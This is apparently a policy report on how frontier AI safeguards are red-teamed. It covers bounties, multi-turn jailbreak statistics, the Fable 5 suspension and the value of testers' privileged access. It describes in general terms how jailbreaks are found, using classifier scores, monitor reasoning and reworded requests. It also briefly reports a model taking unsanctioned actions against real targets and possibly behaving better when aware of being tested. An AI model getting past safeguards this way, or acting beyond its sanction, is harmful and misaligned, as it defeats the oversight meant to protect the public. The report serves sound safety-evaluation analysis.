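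The networking company Cisco found a similar pattern in 15 closed models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Cisco compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. Against GPT-5.4, a low single-digit percentage of single prompts succeeded, compared with nearly 25% of the longer attacks. For Claude models, the success rate rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. The longer attacks worked less often than single prompts against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, so adapting to refusals doesn't help the attacker against every model.

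These success rates are for separate attempts, so they don't show whether any one jailbreak worked across many requests. The attacks also differed in ways other than whether they adapted. But a model's result can get much worse without the attacker learning anything about its internals. AISI might still have done far better than FAR.AI's fixed list if it had tested Sol with no labels and no policy text.

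A good score against one adaptive attack isn't proof of robustness either. In *aiXamine*, two open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored 98 and 99 against the adaptive attack, higher than every closed model. Yet FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model, its chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

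### Anthropic's volunteers

Companies also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented programme, in which Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To earn the full amount, a participant had to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

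Anthropic counted 183 people as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. It estimated from usage logs and surveys that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five.

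That result is impressive next to the hours AISI usually needs, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 4,720 hours average about 26 per active participant. Participants spent many of those hours separately learning the same things about the system, whereas one skilled team would build on its own progress. They also ranged from professional red-teamers to newcomers.

The system was also far too strict for a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. Anthropic later built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests, but the volunteers had not attacked that version.

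In some ways the participants had more help than ordinary users. Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the programme it also told them which of their answers were detailed enough, and let them try once more. A real attacker without scientific training might not know whether an answer was any good.

The choice of questions affected the results too. Participants got the hardest question answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. The highest-scoring reports mostly took advantage of the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others produced very long answers that earned points by volume. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

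One report from Anthropic's volunteers, who were testing from the outside, at first looked like a universal jailbreak. It turned out to depend on a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the system, which let users receive up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. AISI found similar flaws in how OpenAI had put ChatGPT Agent together.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the classifiers to the public for about a week. It reported that participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, that four people passed all eight levels, and that one of them used a universal jailbreak. Paid testers had found none in 4,720 hours, but that difference could easily arise between equally strong systems. The result does show that a member of the public with no inside access could find a universal jailbreak for a defence that had withstood the paid attempts.

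### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited outsiders to attack ChatGPT Agent from 29 July 2025. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten of its biology and chemistry questions answered with a single prompt, used in a clean chat each time. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000. Applicants had to have experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

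OpenAI's prize requires a jailbreak to work on all ten questions, which is harder than meeting FAR.AI's 75% threshold. A jailbreak with an independent 75% chance of working on each question would get through all ten only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). A jailbreak that counts as universal on FAR.AI's leaderboard could therefore easily fail to win OpenAI's prize, and an unclaimed prize would not mean that the model had no serious jailbreaks.

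The public may not learn whether anyone claimed the reward. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings, so they can't announce a success themselves. OpenAI ran a similar challenge for GPT-5.5. In July 2026 it made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*, which mentions no earlier winner. The larger reward could mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that OpenAI was more worried about them.

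The rewards that both companies' programmes offer for a jailbreak differ from the cost of finding one. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first programme, mostly for partial successes. FAR.AI's figure of $58 is much closer to the cost of finding a jailbreak, but only for someone who already has its software.

### Breaking in from outside

In February 2026, AISI reported an automated black-box attack that produced universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Inside access is therefore not always necessary, even against the strongest safeguards. Outsiders may well need longer, as OpenAI argued, but developers can't rely on secrecy to stop them.

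According to the interview notes, Gleave thought that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, whereas AISI often needed only hours for Sol. This difference is consistent with inside access saving a lot of time, but Gleave's figure is a rough estimate, and it is unclear from the notes what access or success criterion he assumed.

After a decade of work on attacks against AI systems, Gleave has recently come to think that defenders have the advantage when someone wants detailed help with a harmful project over many exchanges, because the attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 and Sol fit this view. AISI's results for Sol are harder to reconcile with it, because some of those jailbreaks kept working through long agentic tasks. However, Gleave made an exception for requests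 with both legitimate and harmful uses. Such requests are common in cybersecurity, and AISI's jailbreaks were for cyber requests.

Outside results also go out of date quickly. A model may become harder to jailbreak as developers patch the weaknesses they learn about, or easier as attackers keep trying. The startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards on 1 December 2026, and its results also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

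Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers who find a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to report it to the developer. For example, OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems excludes jailbreaks, and the company sends people who want to look for them to its private programmes (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026).

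Developers also disagree about which jailbreaks are serious. Gleave said that FAR.AI had reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak to one company, which said fixing it was "not on our roadmap", while another company treated the same kind of finding as its highest priority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common rating scale for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. One of the scale's four scores measures how easy a jailbreak is to discover. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

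## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1: what findings lead to, and who grants access

OpenAI and Anthropic made repairs in response to the jailbreaks that AISI reported to them. In June 2026, the US government restricted a public model three days after its release because of a jailbreak that neither AISI nor CAISI had found. Three months later, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI.

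### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers blocked most requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the directive gave no details of the security concern.

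The government had acted on a report from a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic confirmed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Separately, a hacker said he had jailbroken the model shortly after its launch (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

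Anthropic argued that the Amazon finding was minor. It repeated the work with less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also said it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches only this "safety margin", and Anthropic said Amazon's finding fell within it.

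That description is reasonable for the vulnerability-finding but less convincing for the exploit code. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. The code may have been harmless, since other models could write it, but the safeguards still let through a type of request they were supposed to stop.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to resolve the jailbreak and had imposed the restrictions "reluctantly" when the company was less than cooperative, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in three phone calls that the bypass was not a jailbreak that would open up the model without its guardrails. The two sides were partly arguing about the word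 "jailbreak", since Anthropic's own statement called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

### What ended the suspension

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5's users regained access the next day. Press accounts of how long the controls lasted range from two weeks, in Fortune (2026), to three, in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

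By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Like OpenAI's score of 0% on CyberGym, the 99% figure measures only how well the fix works against the attack that prompted it.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, it is hard to see a technical case for the ban. But the only public source for this assessment is Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in a favorable one.

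Anthropic also promised to give designated US government partners earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the evaluators, and provide computing power for their tests. It said it would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government did not say whether the classifier alone would have been enough.

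### Was the GPT-5.6 finding more serious?

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to initially limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

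| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | Amazon researchers | AISI |
| What it allowed | Finding vulnerabilities and, once, an exploit demonstration | Many kinds of hacking request, including long agentic tasks |
| State of the model | Already public | Not yet released |
| US government action | Export control directive | Request for a limited release |
| Reported reason | A jailbreak | Advanced capabilities and security concerns |
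| Duration | 18 days | 13 days of limited preview |

Performance Golf's headline called the two models' flaws similar, but there is a good case that AISI's finding was the more serious. One way to test this is with the draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July. It rates a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attacks it works for
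- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure gets the lowest overall rating, whatever its other scores. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score zero, because weaker models could already do everything it unlocked. AISI's jailbreaks would score much higher on the first two measures, because they worked across many requests and didn't appear to reduce Sol's hacking performance.

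AISI's jailbreaks would score low on the last measure, since specialists developed them with inside access and kept them confidential. Amazon's technique may have been much easier to find, since Anthropic said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The technique also worked on a product that anyone could use, whereas OpenAI had tried to block AISI's specific jailbreaks before Sol's public release.

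AISI's finding was therefore much stronger evidence of weak safeguards, though it's less clear which jailbreak was more dangerous when it was found. Anthropic also drafted the scale after the suspension, and the scale supports Anthropic's side of the argument. The scale is somewhat less suspect because Amazon helped develop it.

AISI had also tested Fable 5. Anthropic said that AISI, the US government, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI often needed only hours to find one in Sol. This suggests that Fable 5 was better defended, but Anthropic did not say how many of the thousands of hours were AISI's or what access AISI's testers had.

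The US government's responses don't match the severity of the jailbreaks. It treated the model with the narrower known weakness more harshly, and AISI's result was not its reported reason for limiting GPT-5.6. It's unclear whether American officials knew about that result when they requested the limits. Anthropic said that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases if applied as a general standard. Anthropic is probably right, because every model has narrow jailbreaks.

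### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to selected US organisations. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give AISI the model for testing before the release. This was the first time Anthropic had done so, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Anthropic came closest to giving a reason when it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to international partners, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. But Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed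 out that the government had limited Mythos 5 to US organisations too, and that AISI had still tested it.

Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because it was not free to choose who got access. In July, CNBC reported that the companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners, though a White House official called participation voluntary (both reported in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Another possible reason is an accident that summer, when Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI capability evaluation with internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. It gave neither as its reason for withholding Mythos 5.1.

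On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, which would be consistent with that policy if American agencies had finished testing it first.

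*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released two days before the Politico report. Neither company had confirmed that it was withholding the models, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model. He said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that were jumps in capability across the industry.

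The lack of a Mythos 5.1 test probably mattered less for jailbreaks than the headlines suggested. The model has relaxed safeguards and goes to vetted organisations, so a test would mostly have measured its capabilities. The public uses Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model but stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Sol was also important to test, because it was released to the public with the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI can attack public models like any other customer, but only after release, when the developer has lost the chance to fix problems beforehand.

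AISI still had access to some of the newest models. On 1 December it published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Running a model with its safeguards off normally requires the developer's help, so OpenAI was evidently cooperating. AISI said it planned to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Straits Times.

AISI and Anthropic were also still working together, which is some evidence against a serious falling-out. On 23 October, they published separate investigations of the summer's accident side by side. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But in September neither had said whether AISI would receive Mythos 5.1 later, and the December results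 covered only OpenAI's models.

### Who may publish what

The institutes and companies appear not to have published the texts of their voluntary agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer can delay a result, remove details from it or stop AISI from publishing it.

The British government is also inconsistent about which tests it will confirm. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, another minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, when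 asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI had just tested Astra.

If the government confirms tests only when it chooses to, a missing result, such as the one for GPT-5.4's safeguards, is hard to interpret.

AISI publishes findings that embarrass developers. In August it reported Mythos 5's attacks on real targets, and in September it reported Astra's unsanctioned attacks. Both reports covered how the models behaved with safeguards off. The most detailed results about safeguards, including the universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, appeared in OpenAI's own system cards. OpenAI was candid in disclosing them, but it chose to report the time as "often within hours" instead of giving the hours for each round.

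### What each side stands to lose

A developer that lets AISI test its models gets a skilled red team at the taxpayer's expense, and its safety claims become more credible. But it has to commit staff time and share confidential information, and it risks a bad result shortly before a release. If the results become too unwelcome, the developer can share less internal information, send models later or stop sending them.

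AISI needs that access for its next test, which gives it a reason to be tactful when reporting on the last one. There is no direct evidence that it has softened a finding. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within a month of AISI's critical report on Mythos 5, but the White House's request explains this at least as well as retaliation does. Even without any threat, an institute might avoid fights over publication if it could lose a year of access as a result.

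The American government has much more leverage than the British government. It showed in June that it could take a company's best model off the market, so a developer that can't satisfy both governments will probably choose to satisfy the American one.

The Fable 5 case also gives developers a reason to invite fewer testers. If ten outside groups test a model and each has an independent 20% chance of finding a narrow jailbreak, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% for a single group. If any such finding can lead to a suspension, the company that tests most thoroughly runs the greatest risk of one. A published threshold for government action would reduce this problem if it distinguished narrow jailbreaks from universal ones.

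### Laws that could compel access

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can do this to check compliance when a developer's documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

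This power probably covers safeguard testing. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, so the Commission could reasonably want to check the results by attacking the model itself. But Article 92 gives access to the "model" and doesn't mention the classifiers, monitors and account enforcement around it. The Commission might have to argue that it is entitled to see live classifier labels, which OpenAI gave AISI voluntarily.

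The Act mainly regulates models that a developer puts on the EU market, so it does not give the Commission a general right to test models before release. A model available only to US organisations, like Mythos 5.1, may fall outside the Act. The Act also doesn't help AISI, which has no comparable power in Britain.

No US federal law gives CAISI a general right to test a model. In May 2026, Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* described a planned executive order that would set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. President Trump issued an order on 2 June. The review was to cover only closed models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, so developers that publish their weights would avoid it. Only the participating companies can see the framework's details, according to an article carried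 by the AI Now Institute. It is therefore unclear whether the reviewers must test safeguards as well as capabilities.

Three of those companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reviewed a draft of the rules and asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares versions of a model during development. The White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

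Export controls let the government restrict who may receive a technology, but do not give it a right to test that technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June directive as an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models. Such controls can still lead to testing access indirectly. Anthropic announced its offer of wider testing on the day the controls ended, and other developers may now find a "voluntary" request hard to refuse. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

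California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't entitle the state to test the model, and a developer could apparently meet the reporting requirement by stating that no outside evaluators were involved.

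## What privileged access can and cannot show

OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, and added that the testers had seen information that real attackers would not have. Outsiders may simply need longer to find such jailbreaks, or the result may exaggerate the danger. The correct interpretation depends on the kind of access the testers had and on what someone wants to conclude from the test.

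The debate about access is older than these tests. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss rare failures, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. They argued that testers find more problems when they have access to a system's internals, even if the public will never have that access. They also concluded that nobody can interpret a test properly without knowing what access the testers had.

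Naming a tester's level of access isn't enough to describe it, because people use the names differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines access as black-box if the tester sees only the model's outputs, even if the developer has removed the model's refusals and switched off its classifiers. Access is grey-box if the tester can also see how the classifiers respond. The paper treats information about the safeguards and the time allowed for testing as separate matters. A list of what the testers saw and could switch off is therefore more useful than a label.

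### What each kind of access saves

In 2024, AISI published a list of what an independent tester needs: a version of the model without refusal training, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have since provided much of this, along with live information about how their safeguards respond.

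| Access | What it saves the tester | Could an attacker get it another way? | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Guessing what the developer prohibits | Partly, from public usage policies and from what the system blocks | Shortens the search, but makes it clearer that an answer breaks the rules |
| Classifier labels or scores | Guessing which layer stopped an attempt, or how narrowly | Partly, by inference over many attempts | Weakens the time as an estimate for outsiders |
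| Monitor's reasoning | Guessing why the monitor blocked an answer | Mostly not, without a leak | Weakens the time further |
| Versions without safeguards | Getting past one layer in order to study another | Not for a closed model, without a leak or theft | Supports claims about single layers, and shows whether jailbroken answers are any good |
| Exemption from bans | Losing accounts and starting again | Partly, with more accounts, if identity checks allow it | Leaves open whether the developer would have caught the attacker |

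Policy text is the least worrying item in the table. Anthropic gave the government testers the specific requests it prohibits and the criteria for judging answers, so that they could focus on important areas instead of "searching blindly". This saves time and makes the finding more solid, because in a dispute like the one over Claude Fable 5, testers with the policy can at least show whether an answer breaks the developer's own rules.

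Live feedback affects the search much more. A classifier's score shows how strongly it flagged an attempt, while a label shows only whether it did. The monitor's written reasoning is more informative still because it includes the grounds for the decision. OpenAI wrote that this visibility let its private testers probe likely weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary product access would have. OpenAI describes the monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights it has published, so outsiders can study a related model, though not the version OpenAI trained for GPT-5.6.

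Results from versions without safeguards need the most careful interpretation. If testers remove the refusal training and find harmful answers that the monitor lets through, they have found a gap in the monitor but haven't yet jailbroken the product, because an attacker would also have to get the model to write those answers despite its refusal training.

The same versions can also make a result less alarming, by showing that a jailbreak makes the model's answers much worse. Charnock and colleagues argue more generally that greater access reduces both false positives, where testers overestimate a danger, and false negatives, where they miss one.

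Developers exempt testers from bans because repeated bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results vary more, according to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). The paper, whose authors include three AISI researchers, describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse below a set level. Its testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them each time they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks that stop a banned user from opening a new account.

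Clymer and colleagues also list advantages that people don't usually think of as access. Their testers may attempt the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest, whereas someone with a real project needs particular answers at particular stages. The testers also learn how correct each answer is, while a novice may lose weeks before discovering that an answer is wrong. A test that gives no inside information can therefore still be easier than a real attack.

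### A lock with three dials

Feedback can make a search much shorter. Suppose a lock has three dials with ten positions each, and only one combination opens it. Someone who can test only whole combinations may need 1,000 tries. If each dial clicks at the right position, they can set the dials one at a time, in at most ten tries per dial, or 30 in total. If each dial also shows whether its position is too high or too low, they need at most four tries per dial, or 12 in total. The click is like a classifier's label, and the high-or-low reading is like its score.

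The same combination opens the lock in all three cases. The feedback cut the longest possible search by 97% or more, but it didn't create the combination. Anyone who learns the combination can open a copy of the lock on the first try, even if that copy gives no feedback.

We can't infer from the lock example how much feedback helps against a real system. Even for locks, the benefit depends on the number of dials. Clicks reduce the maximum number of tries from 100 to 20 with two dials, a factor of five, and from 10,000 to 40 with four, a factor of 250. Unlike a lock's dials, AI safeguards don't have a fixed number of positions, and their layers may interact. For example, a change that gets a request past the classifier may make the model refuse it.

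The saving also depends on how many combinations work. If 100 of the 1,000 combinations opened the lock, someone trying them at random would succeed after about ten tries on average, and listening for clicks would hardly help. Inside access should therefore help testers little against a badly defended model, where almost any competent attack works, and much more against a well-defended one. If so, a single correction factor for inside access would be too large for the weakest systems and too small for the strongest.

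### "Real attackers lack this access"

The usual objection to these tests is that real attackers lack the testers' access, so the results overstate the risk. The objection is right about time. A jailbreak found "within hours" by testers who had live labels and the monitor's reasoning is poor evidence of how long an outsider would need. That time matters because OpenAI concedes in its GPT-5.6 card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort to find them.

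The objection is not a reason to doubt that the flaw is real. The testers could see the labels, but the jailbreak didn't depend on them, so the same system should respond to the same prompt in the same way when nobody can see them. The released system may respond differently if the testers attacked a version missing some safeguards, or if the developer changed the system before release.

Testers can check for both by running the finished jailbreak from an ordinary account on the public product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access works very well for confirming a rare jailbreak, although finding one that way is slow. If testers leave account enforcement on, they can also see how many answers the jailbreak yields before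 a ban. OpenAI did not report such a check for AISI's jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

The objection is also weak when the finder can pass the jailbreak on. Clymer and colleagues express the effect of safeguards as extra time. If a project needs *r* answers and the user can use *Q* answers a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. For example, a project that needs 60 answers at three a day takes 20 days without safeguards. If an outsider needs 40 days to develop a jailbreak, the total is 60 days. Inside access might cut those 40 days to four, and a report based on the shorter figure would badly understate how long the safeguards delay that outsider. But for someone who receives a finished universal jailbreak, *E*(*r*) is close to zero, and the project takes about 20 days regardless of who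 found the jailbreak or how.

#### Why testers should have an advantage

Designers of secure systems assume that the attacker knows the design. They call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer who argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key.

The principle applies most clearly to policy text and descriptions of how the safeguards work. These documents are fixed, many people inside a company can read them, and one leak would make them public. The principle applies less clearly to live labels and the monitor's reasoning, which are produced anew for each attempt. To get those, an attacker would need continuing access to the developer's systems or a good copy of the safeguards.

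Secrecy is harder to restore for a safeguard system than for a cipher. If somebody steals a cipher's key, its owner can choose a new one and keep the design. A safeguard system has no equivalent of a key. Its details are worth keeping secret because, if they leak, the developer has to retrain classifiers or rewrite policies, and some of the weaknesses may survive.

Testing adds to the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that information about classifier weaknesses and ways around safeguards could help attackers if testers stored it badly or misused it, and that testers who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. They think companies can probably manage these possible risks, for example with temporary accounts and records of who opened which files. AISI gives staff access to sensitive material only if their role requires it, and uses code names for companies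 and individual tests.

Another argument for inside access doesn't depend on leaks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving a red team extra advantages because a bad actor might put in much more effort. A few specialists working to a release deadline can't match the total time that everyone else will later spend trying to break a public model. Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 attracted thousands of hours of work in about a week. Inside access partly makes up for this difference. Nobody has measured whether it makes up for too little or too much, so the objection's word "overstates" is an untested assumption.

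#### What bans, rate limits and patches change

The best argument in the developer's favour is that some safeguards work only over time, and privileged tests often turn them off. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, divides safeguards into three groups. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous users away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new attacks appear. If the developer has agreed not to ban the testers' accounts and the version being tested stays unchanged during the round, the test mainly measures system safeguards.

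Suppose the lock allows ten tries a day. Someone who can hear the clicks opens it within three days, while someone who can't may need 100. If the lock instead freezes for good after 50 wrong tries, someone who can hear the clicks still always gets in, because they never need more than 30 tries, but someone who can't has only a 5% chance. Similarly, an attacker without inside information has to make more attempts, and each one is another chance to get caught, so the threat of a ban is a bigger obstacle for them. A test that provides inside information and removes the threat of a ban may therefore be much easier than a real attack.

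A ban protects less well against a crowd. If 20 strangers each get 50 tries at identical locks and choose their combinations at random, there is about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95²⁰). If they divide the combinations among themselves, one is certain to succeed. Whoever succeeds can then give the combination to the other 19.

Quick patching can limit the damage from a jailbreak, but Clymer and colleagues show that an ordinary test doesn't account for this. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get every prohibited request answered in one sitting. In their example, a novice can use at most three answers a day, so a developer that patches every 24 hours might remove the jailbreak when the novice's project has barely begun. In their test, the developer therefore patches its system after every three successful answers or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. The 24-hour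 cycle is hypothetical, and Anthropic expected its own adjustments to take one to ten days.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With illustrative numbers, the estimated risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because people planning serious harm would still have weeks or months of work to do. A developer that could respond within one month would have time to fix the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so the three-month figure illustrates the argument and isn't a forecast.

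This defence depends on the harm being slow. Clymer and colleagues admit that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time to stop a much faster attack. Their example fits a novice working on a biological weapon better than an AI agent searching for software flaws, and AISI's reported jailbreaks for Sol were for cyber requests. Patching also requires the developer to know about the jailbreak. Unlike AISI, a criminal has a strong incentive not to report one, and a jailbreak that works well may not trigger the classifiers that would otherwise reveal it.

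Tests can also overstate the risk. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative tests could be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. That matters more now that the US government has taken a model off the market over a jailbreak. They propose keeping the testers' advantages, then using separate measurements to correct for bans and patching. This is better than weakening the test, because a tester who never finds the jailbreak can't measure how quickly the developer would have stopped someone using it.

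### When testers with access find nothing

It is also a mistake to read too much into a test that finds no jailbreak. Such a result is better evidence of robustness if the testers had inside access than if they worked from outside. In the lock example, suppose one dial is broken, so no combination opens the lock. Someone who can hear the clicks finds this out after trying all ten positions of that dial, while someone who can't has to try all 1,000 combinations to be sure.

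Nobody can try every possible prompt, so testing can't establish with certainty that a model is impossible to jailbreak. Casper and colleagues observe that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Such queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Casper and colleagues saw more promise in understanding a model's internal computations, though they called doing this thoroughly for large systems an open problem. Grey-box access to labels and a monitor's reasoning provides much less than that understanding. It helps testers search more effectively, but if they find no jailbreak, their evidence is still only that the search failed.

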